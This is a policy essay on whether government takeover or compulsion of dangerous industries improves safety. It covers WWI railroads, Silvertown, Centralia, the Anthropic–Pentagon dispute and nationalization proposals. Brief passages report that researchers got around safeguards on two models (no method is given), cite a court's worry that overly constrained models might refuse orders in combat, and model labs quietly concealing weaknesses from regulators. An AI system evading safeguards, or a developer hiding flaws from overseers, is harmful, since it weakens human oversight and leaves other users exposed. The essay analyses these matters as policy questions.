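McAdoo set up a Safety Section in February 1918 and recruited Hiram Belnap to run it. Belnap had headed the safety bureau at the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that regulated railroads. The new section spread uniform practices, looked for unsafe ones and created safety organizations on lines that had none. *Railroad accidents* (Belnap, 1918) set out what the Administration expected of these organizations. Since the railroads no longer competed, the Administration could impose a precaution on all of them without any line losing traffic to a less careful rival. Belnap died that October, and an assistant took over.

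Federal control made safety violations harder to punish. Before the takeover, a railroad that broke a federal safety law paid the fine with its owners' money. During federal control, a fine would only have moved money from one part of the government to another, and McAdoo concluded that it would "manifestly be no punishment". The Commission therefore sent its reports of violations to the Administration's mechanical department, which was supposed to correct them. By the end of 1918, the Commission had sent 108 reports covering 682 violations. Its safety bureaus told the Administration that practices had improved substantially in the places concerned. That suggests the arrangement had some effect, although McAdoo gives no figures for the improvement and had an interest in reporting success.

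Frank McManamy, the head of the mechanical department, was also the Commission's chief inspector of locomotives. McAdoo had put him in charge of locomotive repairs in February 1918 and later added car repairs and the enforcement of safety laws to his duties. This gave the Administration the Commission inspectors' knowledge of where the defective engines were. McManamy's department sent 2,065 locomotives to other companies' repair shops, and the number repaired each week rose by about 21 percent.

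But McManamy now had to get locomotives back into service quickly and also judge whether they were safe. McAdoo's reports contain no sign that he passed dangerous engines. If he had, the Commission could no longer have imposed a fine that hurt the railroad financially.

The Federal Control Act did offer another kind of penalty, up to two years in prison for anyone who knowingly violated an order made under it. The government could have used this against a manager who ignored a safety order, but McAdoo's account of enforcement mentions only correction.

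### What happened to deaths and injuries?

These rounded figures come from the Interstate Commerce Commission's accident reports. The last column compares workers' deaths with the average number of people the major railroads employed.

| Year | All deaths | Workers killed | Workers injured | Workers killed per 1,000 employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1916 | 10,000 | 2,900 | 177,000 | 1.8 |
| 1917 | 10,100 | 3,200 | 174,000 | 1.8 |
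| 1918 (federal control) | 9,300 | 3,400 | 156,000 | 1.9 |
| 1919 (federal control) | 7,000 | 2,100 | 131,000 | 1.1 |
| 1920 (federal control until March 1) | 7,000 | 2,600 | 149,000 | 1.3 |
| 1921 | 6,000 | 1,400 | 105,000 | 0.9 |

*Death Rode the Rails* (Aldrich 2010) reports that railroads killed nearly 12,000 people in 1907 and were the country's largest cause of violent death. Railroad deaths had already been falling before the war, so a further decline after 1917 is weak evidence that federal control helped.

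Total railroad deaths fell by about 800 in 1918, but this had little to do with how the government ran the trains. About 1,000 fewer trespassers died while walking on the tracks or stealing rides, probably because many of the men who used to do so had joined the army or gone to work in the war industries. Workers' deaths increased, and passenger deaths rose from a little over 300 in 1917 to roughly 500.

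Heavier traffic explains little of the increase, since freight per mile of railroad grew by only 2 percent in the first ten months of 1918. Changes in the workforce probably mattered more. The draft and high wages in war plants had taken many skilled mechanics, and the unions agreed to relax the rules for promoting helpers and apprentices. They also waived their limits on working hours, so repair shops ran 60 or 70 hours a week. The Administration arguably did well to keep the death rate among workers almost unchanged under these conditions, though private managers might have done as well.

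The large improvement came in 1919, when the fighting had ended but the government still ran the railroads. Freight traffic fell by about a tenth, and experienced men came home from the army. Repair shops had already cut their day to eight hours in December 1918. If every railroad worker's hours had fallen from 60 to 48 a week, and each hour had stayed equally dangerous, the death rate would have dropped from 1.9 to about 1.5 per 1,000. It actually fell to 1.1, so shorter hours can't explain all of the improvement, even on this generous assumption. Lighter traffic, more experienced workers and safer practices may each explain part of the rest.

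In 1920, freight traffic was back at about its 1918 level, and private owners ran the railroads for ten months of the year. The death rate among workers rose but was still about a third lower than in 1918, so some of the improvement outlasted both the war and federal control. In 1921, when the railroads were under private management all year, a business slump reduced traffic by about a quarter and the death rate fell below its 1919 level.

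These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of federal control because the government took over nearly all the major railroads at once. Hausman, by contrast, could compare nuclear plants that changed hands with others that did not. The railroad figures show at most that federal control did not prevent a large improvement in safety once the pressure of war had eased.

McAdoo's figures for soldiers allow a somewhat closer comparison. Under federal control, between January 1918 and the armistice that November, the railroads carried 6.5 million troops and 30 died in train accidents, or nearly 5 per million. McAdoo credited the low toll largely to the slow speed of special troop trains, which averaged about 20 miles an hour. But in the last eight months of 1917, when private companies ran almost all of these journeys, 9 soldiers died out of 2.2 million carried, or about 4 per million. The death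 rate did not fall under federal control, though there were too few deaths to show that it made troop trains more dangerous.

### The wrecks at Hammond and Nashville

Two of the worst train wrecks in American history happened in the summer of 1918. On June 22, near Hammond, Indiana, an engineer fell asleep and drove an empty troop train past warning signals into the back of a stopped circus train. About 86 people died. On July 9, two passenger trains collided head-on on a single track in Nashville, Tennessee, after the crew of one failed to make sure the other had passed. At least 101 people died.

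Wooden passenger cars made both wrecks deadlier because they broke apart far more easily than steel ones. Private owners had bought those cars over many years, and the Administration could not have replaced them in six months. It also did not make replacing them a priority. By the end of 1918 it had ordered 100,000 freight cars of standard design but had only tentative plans for steel passenger coaches. The war effort needed freight cars more urgently, and a survey that November had found enough passenger cars in the country as a whole. The survey covered how many cars there were and where they were needed, not how well they would protect passengers in a crash.

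The Hammond wreck also strengthened the case for automatic train control, equipment that applies the brakes when an engineer ignores a signal. Installing it meant buying devices for both locomotives and track, and most of the benefit would come after the government had given the railroads back.

### Why a short takeover discouraged long-term investment

Suppose a signal system costs $10 million, lasts 20 years and prevents $1 million of accident losses a year. It is worth buying. But a government that expects to run the railroad for only two years will see $2 million of the benefit, so it has little reason to pay for the system.

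The Federal Control Act was meant to solve this problem. The president could order improvements, lend the company the money and charge it interest. The company would keep the improvement, and its guaranteed payment would rise to include a return on the cost. Owners might still object if they bore only half of the losses from accidents, because the signal system would then save them $9 million over the 18 years after the company returned to private control, which is less than it cost. The Act let them claim compensation for losses caused by improvements the president ordered.

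The government spent about $600 million on improvements in 1918, justifying them as necessary for the war. After the armistice it could no longer use that argument. McAdoo said planning improvements for the whole system would be difficult without the companies' cooperation, and that 21 months would be too short even with it, according to Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*. He asked Congress to extend federal control by five years, Financial History reports, but Congress returned the railroads to their owners on March 1, 1920.

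### Had the government run the railroads down?

The owners soon demanded compensation, complaining that the government had neglected their property. Their claims were difficult to settle because the Act had named two kinds of evidence that could support different answers: how much each company had spent on maintenance in the three years before July 1917, and the condition of the property at the beginning and end of federal control.

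Spending was easier to measure, but wages and prices had risen steeply. Suppose a company used to spend $1 million a year on labor to maintain its track, and wages then doubled. The government would need to spend $2 million to buy the same number of hours. If inexperienced workers did only 80 percent as much in an hour, the same work would cost $2.5 million. The owners argued that the government should pay for this loss of efficiency as well, and the Administration disagreed.

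If engineers had inspected the property at the start of federal control, comparing its condition then and later would have avoided this argument. But the Administration did not appoint an official to organize such a survey until September 1918, eight months after the takeover. The engineers then had to work out what condition the track and buildings had been in on December 31, 1917.

The evidence on the condition of trains was fairly favorable to the government. The share of freight cars needing repair fell from 7 percent in July 1918 to 5.3 percent by the end of the year, and more than 1,000 repaired locomotives stood in reserve for the winter, compared with none a year earlier. But these figures come from the Railroad Administration, leave out 1919 and don't cover track, where neglect can take years to become obvious.

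The Administration eventually settled with the companies one by one, for much less in total than they had claimed. It remained in existence until 1926, largely to finish this work. The settlements don't establish how much the track had deteriorated, since a company might have accepted a low offer to avoid years in court.

### What the 1920 law changed

The Transportation Act of 1920 returned the railroads to private ownership under stronger regulation. It required the Interstate Commerce Commission to set rates that would let the railroads as a group earn a fair return, initially 5.5 percent, plus up to half a percentage point for improvements. Companies that earned more than 6 percent had to give up half of the excess. Congress was trying to prevent another shortage of money like the one before the war, and the Act left owners with a financial stake in how their railroads performed.

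Better finances can help safety if the companies also have a reason to spend the money on it. Aldrich makes this argument about a later period, according to Hagley's *Back on Track American Railroad Accidents and Safety 1965-2015*. Looser price regulation after 1980 gave railroads more money to repair track and dangerous crossings, while a federal safety agency drew attention to the problems.

The 1920 Act also let the Commission order a railroad to install automatic train control, with at least two years' notice and a penalty of $100 for each day the company refused. In 1922 the Commission ordered 49 railroads to install it on at least one section of passenger line each. The penalty was small, at $36,500 a year, but private owners once again bore it. Congress had given the Commission power to require an investment that neither a temporary government manager nor a private owner had enough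 reason to make voluntarily.

### A lab whose owners expect it back

A guarantee based on past income would suit few frontier labs. A lab that had lost money for three years would receive nothing, and a fast-growing one would receive far less than it expected to earn. The Federal Control Act let the president negotiate a different payment when past earnings were an unfair guide, and most labs could make that argument. The negotiated terms would affect safety, because a fixed payment would remove the owners' reason to press for an early release, whereas a payment linked to sales would preserve it.

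The promise to return the property in good condition would cause a more serious problem. A railroad returned with the same track and locomotives can still carry freight, but a lab returned after two years with the same models would have lost most of its value because its rivals would have moved ahead. Its owners would therefore want the government to promise to keep the lab near the front of the field.

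Suppose a lab is worth $500 billion at the takeover, and a one-year pause in training for safety would reduce that to $200 billion. A government that had promised to preserve the lab's value would owe $300 billion for the pause. Officials would feel much of the competitive pressure that federal control was supposed to remove. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a fixed sum that didn't depend on the lab's competitive position when it was returned, but the owners would ask for a very large sum.

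The government should also record the lab's condition on the first day. An inventory could cover its models, computers, security systems, unfinished safety tests and research staff. Without one, owners could later blame officials for weaknesses that already existed, and officials could cut safety work without leaving clear evidence. An inventory could not, however, bring back researchers who had resigned.

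In one respect, a short takeover might do less harm to safety investment at a lab than it did on the railroads. A signal system lasts for decades, but much of the equipment and testing for an AI model stays useful for only months or years. Officials who expected to stay two years would see most of the benefit from isolating test systems or testing a new model for dangerous abilities. They would have less reason to fund alignment research that might take five years to produce a usable method.

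Officials would also tend to protect whatever the emergency made most valuable. McAdoo accepted slow troop trains because getting soldiers safely to their ships was part of winning the war. Officials who took over a lab for national defense would have a similar reason to keep its models from being stolen or failing in military use. They might pay less attention to the risk that a model being tested would attack an unrelated company's network, unless someone outside the chain of command could stop the test.

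## What happens when a government overrides a company's safety objections?

Railroad managers had asked the American government to take over their lines, but other companies have objected that a government's demands were dangerous. Their engineers may understand the danger better than officials do, but a company can also exaggerate a risk to avoid unwelcome work, or ignore one that is obvious to an inspector.

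### The TNT plant at Silvertown

In 1915 the British army's shortage of shells for the Western Front brought down the government, and the new minister of munitions, David Lloyd George, began converting factories to war work. The chemical company Brunner Mond had an idle plant at Silvertown, in east London, where it had made caustic soda until 1912. Lord Moulton, who ran the government's Explosives Supply Department, wanted to use the plant to purify TNT. About 3,000 people lived nearby, according to The Conversation's *A century on*.

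Brunner Mond wrote in 1923 that it had "strongly expressed" its reluctance to do such dangerous work in a crowded district. Heritage Calling (2017), a blog run by Historic England, quotes the company's chief chemist, who recalled that the process was "manifestly very dangerous" and that the ministry had called it "worth the risk to get the TNT". Both statements date from after the disaster, when the company had good reason to stress its doubts. But Moulton later confirmed that he had known of the danger to civilians, and said he could see no other way to get a purifying works in time.

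On the evening of January 19, 1917, a fire broke out where workers melted the TNT. Minutes later 53 tons of it exploded. The blast killed 73 people, injured hundreds and damaged as many as 70,000 properties.

The government's inquiry couldn't establish what had started the fire, partly because the two workers nearest to it had died. It agreed with Brunner Mond's objection to the location, judging the site totally unsuitable for a TNT plant, but it also blamed the company for negligence, according to the Museum of London's *Silvertown Explosion 1917*. Three weeks before the explosion, a government inspector had found TNT on the floor and metal tools, which can strike sparks, in the building.

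Officials had several chances to reduce the danger without giving up the TNT. The 1875 explosives law would have imposed strict rules on where and how companies made TNT, but the government had exempted TNT in 1910. After a fatal TNT explosion in Scotland in 1915, a committee recommended ending the exemption, and the government ignored the advice. In 1916 another purifying plant opened at Gadbrook, in Cheshire, away from populated areas. It had stricter safety standards and produced more than Silvertown, but Silvertown stayed open. Urgency may have justified using the London site in 1915, but that justification seems much weaker a year later.

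The plant also held far more TNT than it needed. It purified about nine tons a day, so 53 tons was nearly six days' output, and much of that was in railway wagons awaiting transport. The inquiry recommended storing TNT well away from the processing plant. Moulton's department could have required this when it overruled the company.

Nobody publicly took responsibility for the explosion. In February 1917 Colonel Yate, a member of Parliament, asked the Ministry of Munitions who had allowed so much explosive to accumulate in a crowded neighborhood. The minister declined to discuss it until the inquiry had finished, according to *East London Explosion* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. In April the ministry refused to publish the inquiry's report, though it had released a summary, saying that details of manufacture might help the enemy (Hansard, 1917). That was a reasonable argument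 during the war, but the report stayed secret until 1957. A government that had pressed a lab into a dangerous training run would have a similar argument for secrecy, and it might be harder to say when secrecy was no longer justified.

The government eventually paid about £3 million in compensation, including £185,000 to Brunner Mond. In the spending model's terms, the company bore a very small share of the loss, and the officials who had insisted on the site paid nothing.

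In June 1917 another TNT factory exploded at Hooley Hill, near Manchester, and killed more than 40 people. The ministry only then acted on the inquiry's advice and brought TNT under the explosives law, so that new factories needed a license. Secrecy can't fully explain the delay, because the ministry had the report. Publication might have brought more pressure to act on it.

### The mine at Centralia

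In the American coal industry, the government wanted more caution than the mine owners did. President Truman seized most of the country's soft-coal mines in May 1946 to end a strike, under wartime authority from Congress. The interior secretary, Julius Krug, took charge through a new Coal Mines Administration, while the companies' managers kept running daily operations. Krug then reached an agreement with John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, that provided for a federal safety code. Federal inspectors had been able to enter mines since 1941 but could not make owners fix the hazards they found. As the mines' operator, the government could now order managers to comply with the code.

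One of the seized mines was Centralia No. 5, in Illinois, which was dry and full of coal dust. Coal dust can explode, and miners prevent this by covering it with powdered rock that doesn't burn. The state's inspector, Driscoll Scanlan, repeatedly reported the danger, and federal inspectors found the same violations from 1942 onward. *The Reporter and the Mine Disaster* (Boomhower, 2018) recounts that the company ignored both. Managers said the improvements would take too much time and money and they had a patriotic duty to keep up production, according to a book review in the Illinois Times. In March 1946, four local union officials wrote to the governor, asking him to "please save our lives".

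State officials did little. Scanlan said he had begged the state's mining director, Robert Medill, to close the mine, and that Medill had answered, "We'll just have to take that chance." Medill told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch that he didn't remember the conversation, and that Scanlan could have closed the mine himself. Scanlan did have the legal power, but he feared for his job. He replied that he would have closed the mine half a dozen times if he had been in "a real civil service", where Medill could not easily have dismissed him.

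Federal control did not fix the problem. In testimony reproduced in Past Daily's *John L. Lewis*, Lewis told Congress that a federal inspector had reported too much coal dust and too little air in the mine in November 1946. Lewis said Krug's explanation for not enforcing the code was that the inspector had not reported "imminent danger".

On March 25, 1947, blasting ignited coal dust in the mine, and 111 of the 142 men inside died, including three of the four who had signed the letter to the governor. The Bureau of Mines found that the dust and the blasting methods violated both state law and the federal code, according to the United States Mine Rescue Association's *Centralia No. 5 Mine Explosion*. Managers had spread rock dust in the main haulage tunnels, and the explosion stopped spreading when it reached the treated sections. But they had stopped treating the tunnels 500 to 1,000 feet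 short of where men were cutting coal, and nobody had made them treat the rest.

By April 3, Krug had closed 518 mines as unsafe, which suggests he could have acted earlier. But Lewis also told Congress that, according to the director of the Bureau of Mines, only two mines in the country fully complied with the code. If that was true, strict enforcement would have shut down almost the entire industry, even though the government had seized the mines to keep coal moving. Krug was responsible for enforcing the code, and he would also have had to explain the resulting coal shortage.

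Federal control also weakened another check, the miners' ability to refuse to enter a mine they considered dangerous. The miners had stopped work on November 20, 1946, mainly over their contract, although Lewis said he had also hoped for better safety terms. The government took the union to court, and the men returned on December 7. Lewis was not a neutral witness, since critics were asking why he had not acted on his own copies of the inspection reports, but his point about the strike is sound because the government that sent the miners back also ran the mines.

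### Anthropic's two limits

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that fire without human involvement. The Pentagon accepted these limits at first, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

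Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until the end of that week to agree. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* reports that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the DPA to make it adapt Claude to military needs. Claude was then the only model used for the military's most sensitive work. A defense official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to the company only because "we need them and we need them now".

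Amodei refused on February 26. DW's *Pentagon pressures Anthropic in escalating AI showdown* (2026) reports that on the day of the meeting, Anthropic had also loosened its general safety policy to stay competitive with other labs. The company said this had nothing to do with the Pentagon. Anthropic seems to have changed that policy because of competition, but it kept the two limits despite a direct threat from its government.

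### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The day after the meeting, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein analyzed the threat in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). He explains that the answer depends on what the government demands.

| Demand | Power in the DPA | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Report training runs and safety tests | Information gathering | President Biden used it for AI in 2023 |
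| Serve the military before other customers | Priority orders | Well established |
| Supply the same model without limits on its use | Priority orders or allocation | Disputed, leaning toward the government |
| Retrain the model to remove its safeguards | Compelled contracts or allocation | Disputed, and harder for the government |

Priority orders apply to something a company already sells. The Defense Production Act also lets the president make a company accept a contract. It lets him allocate materials and services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Presidents have seldom used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have had few chances to define its limits.

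The dispute over contract terms depends on whether Claude without the two limits is a different product. The government could argue that only the terms of sale would change, not the model. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service and it offers nobody a version without them. Under the regulations, a company may normally reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can override both exceptions. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation arguably favors the government.

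Forced retraining looks much more like an order for a new product, and the Act doesn't clearly say that a president can order one. The Supreme Court has recently been skeptical of officials who claim vast powers under ambiguous laws. In 2016, a judge also refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, although the government was relying on a weaker statute. And if training a model is a form of expression, forcing a company to retrain one might violate the First Amendment. Courts haven't settled that question.

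If Anthropic only dropped its contract terms, Claude would still behave as its developers had trained and tested it to behave. Retraining Claude to remove a safeguard would require new tests, because it could also change the model in ways nobody intended, and a customer in a hurry might not wait for the results.

A company can't safely ignore a DPA order while challenging it in court, because disobedience is a crime. It would most likely comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order quickly. The threat of an order can also be enough to make a company comply. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who observed that simply having a power available can give officials enough leverage.

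### Should the law or the supplier set the limits?

Hegseth told Amodei that he would not let any company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, or object to individual uses. This position has a serious democratic argument behind it, which is that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do and voters can remove the officials in charge, whereas nobody elected Anthropic. If every supplier added its own restrictions, commanders would have to plan around many different private rules that companies could change.

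Commanders also need to know that a system will work. The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic had raised concerns with its partner Palantir about Claude's use in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei denied this and said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two exceptions had not held back the military's use of its models.

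The government's argument is stronger against Anthropic's limit on surveillance than against its limit on weapons. Legislatures and courts should decide how far a government may watch its citizens, even if Anthropic's worries are reasonable. The objection to autonomous weapons was partly technical, because Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough to use in them safely, and legalizing such weapons wouldn't change that. The developer's own tests are among the best evidence of reliability, just as Brunner Mond's chemists were among the best sources on TNT. But the military could run its own tests, and requiring weapons to pass them would address the reliability problem without giving a supplier a veto.

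Rozenshtein argues that the dispute arose because Congress had not set substantive rules for military AI. "Any lawful use" restrains the Pentagon only as much as existing law does, and most of that law is older than these systems.

### The supply-chain label in court

Hegseth chose the supply-chain-risk label over the DPA. On March 3 he determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and on March 6 the Pentagon ordered its removal from the department's systems within 180 days, according to the court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Officials more typically apply the label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because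 one treated Claude as too dangerous to use and the other as too important to do without.

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and courts reached opposite conclusions about them. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked two broader measures. President Trump had banned Anthropic across the federal government, and Hegseth had told companies with military contracts that they could not deal with Anthropic at all.

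On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A safeguard can be a hazard in this way, since a model that refuses an order in combat could get people killed, but the majority's reasoning applies to almost any restriction a developer might build in.

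Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The company argued that the Pentagon had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also warned that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse judged a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026).

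A company that refuses a customer's terms normally loses that customer, which here meant a contract worth at most $200 million. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, at least ten times as much. Other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by February. If the ruling stands, a lab that wants a safety limit in a military contract will have to consider how much business it could lose elsewhere by insisting on one.

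### The shutdown of June 2026

Three months after the Pentagon punished Anthropic for being too cautious, the Commerce Department decided that the company had not been cautious enough. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. About a day later, on Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30.

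This account comes from Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), which argues that the government had no trusted process for checking such a claim or choosing a proportionate response. Anthropic said Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It is unclear whether anyone independent tested Amazon's findings. Amazon develops its own models, so officials were relying on one AI company's word about another. Given the hostility between the administration and Anthropic, some observers would call the order retaliation. Rasser's argument doesn't depend on retaliation, because even valid evidence would have deserved a proper process.

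Export controls were also poorly suited to the problem. They restrict who may receive a technology, but an American criminal could do just as much harm as a foreign one by exploiting a weakness in a model's safeguards. It is uncertain whether the law applied, since a foreigner who uses a model on an American server never receives the software. One of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23, arguing that no statute authorized the order.

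If the weakness was serious, the shutdown protected people while it lasted. It also took the models away from everyone who used them for legitimate work, including any security teams that relied on them to find flaws in their own systems. Without public evidence about the weakness, outsiders can't tell whether the protection justified the loss of access.

Labs may also have learned from the order to be more careful about what they disclose. Suppose a lab finds a weakness in a model that earns $50 million a day, so that an 18-day shutdown would cost $900 million. If reporting the weakness to the government carries a 20 percent chance of a shutdown, the expected cost of reporting is $180 million. If the lab instead repairs it quietly, with a 5 percent chance that an outsider finds it first and alerts officials, the expected cost is $45 million. Quiet repair protects that lab's own users, but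 other labs with the same weakness don't hear about it.

The warning about Fable 5 came from another company, so labs might also become more reluctant to give outsiders the access they need for thorough testing. But a lab that expects others to attack its safeguards and report what they find has a strong reason to test those safeguards harder before release.

Officials could encourage disclosure by treating it more leniently than concealment. If the government promised a lab ten days to fix any weakness it reported itself, except in an extreme emergency, the chance of a shutdown after a report might fall to 2 percent. The expected cost of reporting would then be $18 million, less than the expected cost of concealment. Rasser proposes a permanent agency to review AI security, with its own emergency powers and safeguards against capture by industry. Such an agency could make the promise credible,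 whereas a lab would have little reason to trust an informal one.

### When does compulsion add safety?

Compulsion has the best chance of improving safety when officials require a specific precaution that others can inspect, such as rock dusting, and when the enforcer doesn't have to answer for lost production. Demanding more caution is not enough. Krug had a good code but didn't enforce it. Lutnick enforced a restriction at once without showing why it was needed. It also helps if the requirement covers every competitor. The June order applied only to Anthropic, so rivals could win its customers while its models were offline.

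Compulsion is most likely to reduce safety when officials need a product urgently and the company has no practical way to refuse. The danger grows if neither will pay for an accident. The DPA shields companies from liability for obeying its orders, which would put a compelled lab in much the same position as Brunner Mond.

Sometimes a government will still be right to overrule a company. Britain did need shells in 1915. But a government could require the official who gives the order to sign it, answer the company's objections in writing and attach conditions, such as a limit on the amount of TNT at the site. The order could also expire after a few months. Silvertown began purifying TNT in September 1915, so a six-month limit would have required Moulton to justify the site again in March and September of 1916, as a safer alternative became available. For a lab, the period should be shorter,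 because a new model can make both the need and the danger look different within weeks.

Orders to stop should be easier to issue than orders to proceed, because officials can more easily correct a mistaken order to stop. Fable 5 came back after 18 days, though its absence did serious harm to Anthropic and its customers. If a government forces a lab to release a dangerous model or remove its safeguards, reversing the order may not undo the harm.

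## Have nationalized railways, mines and power systems been safer?

An order to a private lab covers one product or decision, and the lab's owners still have the same reasons to resist it. Some critics would rather remove the owners, arguing that labs take risks because investors demand growth and that a lab without investors could be careful. Britain, France and the United States have all run dangerous industries through public corporations, and we can test that argument against decades of accident and investment records.

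### Two proposals for taking over the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic both began as attempts to develop AI more responsibly than big corporations would. In their August 2026 essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders argue that market incentives turned both into the kind of company their founders had feared. They also doubt that the business can ever be profitable, because expensive models lose their value within months and compete with free ones that are only slightly worse.

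If investors come to agree and the companies fail, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take them over and split them in two. The research side would become national laboratories under congressional oversight. Local or regional utilities would run the data centers, under strict rules on what they charge and how they raise capital. The public labs would use only licensed training data, refuse advertising and stop duplicating one another's training runs. They would also stop pursuing artificial general intelligence and concentrate on making AI useful. That last change might do more for safety than public ownership, and Congress could impose it on private labs too.

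The markets have not yet rejected the labs, judging by the valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking that September. Readers of Schneier's blog raised a different objection, that the current administration would not run the labs for the public good.

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would nationalize AI companies without waiting for a collapse. The owners would get no compensation, unlike those whose companies France nationalized in the 1980s. Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and treats control of it as a question of sovereignty. As evidence, Ackerman cites a draft bill that Anthropic supports. By Ackerman's account, it would have regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman also cites a senior Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI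 has a greater than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade, and sees nihilism in people who believe this and keep building.

Ackerman's legal tool is the Defense Production Act. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier essay in Ackerman's newsletter Forever Wars, suggests that when the labs need rescuing, the government could set contract prices just short of confiscation and put the companies into receivership. The essay concedes that the Act may not allow outright nationalization, because its seizure provisions have lapsed. Restoring them wouldn't remove the government's constitutional duty to pay just compensation for property it takes. A bankrupt lab would be cheap to compensate, so the timing that Schneier and Sanders propose is easier legally as well as politically.

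### What a public manager gains and loses by being careful

Removing investors also removes people who profit from improvements. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models this trade-off, with prisons as its main example. A government can hire a private owner to provide a service or employ a manager to run a public facility. Either way, the contract covers the basics but can't anticipate everything. A prison contract might specify beds and meals but not how well the guards should handle a fight.

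The manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). The manager can also put effort i into improving quality, which is worth β(i) after its costs. Society would want the efforts that maximize

c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i.

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone and keeps the savings, while the government bears the loss of quality. To be paid for an improvement, the owner has to bargain with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. The private owner therefore maximizes

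c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i.

The harm b(e) has dropped out, so the owner cuts costs too far. A public manager needs approval for any change, which brings b(e) back into the calculation. But the government can replace the manager and still use part of any good idea. If λ is the fraction of an idea's value that depends on keeping the manager, the manager maximizes

(λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i,

and puts too little effort into both savings and quality.

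As an invented example, let c(e) = 4√e and β(i) = 4√i, in millions of dollars, and let λ = 1/2. If each million dollars of cost-cutting effort does $0.2 million of harm, private ownership produces a total benefit of $6.2 million and public ownership $3.4 million. If the harm is $1.5 million, private ownership produces $1.0 million and public ownership $2.9 million. Hart and colleagues exclude by assumption cases like the second, in which the last cuts do more harm than they save, but note that the model can handle them.

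Private ownership works better when innovation matters and the harm from cost cutting is small or can be limited by contracts or competition. Public ownership works better when cost cutting would do large hidden harm and either innovation is unimportant or public employees have good reasons to innovate. Hart and colleagues would leave weapons production in private hands, because the buyer can test a weapon against written requirements, but would keep the armed forces public. A company that owned nuclear weapons could threaten the government, which might have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting. The government can dismiss a suspect general earlier.

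AI safety meets some of the model's conditions for public ownership and some for private ownership. Nobody can write a contract that defines adequate alignment research, and a lab that skimps on it can harm people who never dealt with the lab. Both facts favor public ownership. (A regulated utility would have the same contracting problem, since Hart and colleagues treat regulation as another incomplete contract.) But better safety methods are also badly needed, and in the model, private owners have the stronger reason to invent them. Leading AI researchers are hard to replace, so λ might be high in a public lab. The civil-service pay that Schneier and Sanders propose would make it harder to reward those researchers for good ideas.

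The main version of the model also assumes that officials want what society wants, which would not hold if they cared most about beating China.

### British trains before and after privatization

Britain nationalized its main railways in 1948 and began to privatize them in 1994, splitting the public operator, British Rail, into about 100 organizations. *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans 2007) examined whether accidents then increased, using records of almost every fatal accident from 1967 to 2003. Accidents had already been falling under British Rail, so simply comparing the two periods would have made the private companies look better than they should. Evans instead measured how fast each type of accident had been declining per kilometer traveled by trains, extended that trend beyond privatization, and compared it with the actual number of accidents. This account comes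 from the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), which Evans also wrote.

| Type of accident | Yearly change in rate under British Rail | Expected number after privatization | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as a person struck by a train | −3.6% | 319 | 209 |
| Fatal train collisions and derailments | −5.0% | 10.8 | 9 |
| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | −1.5% | 43.5 | 28 |
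| Significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal | −4.3% | 1,146 | 915 |

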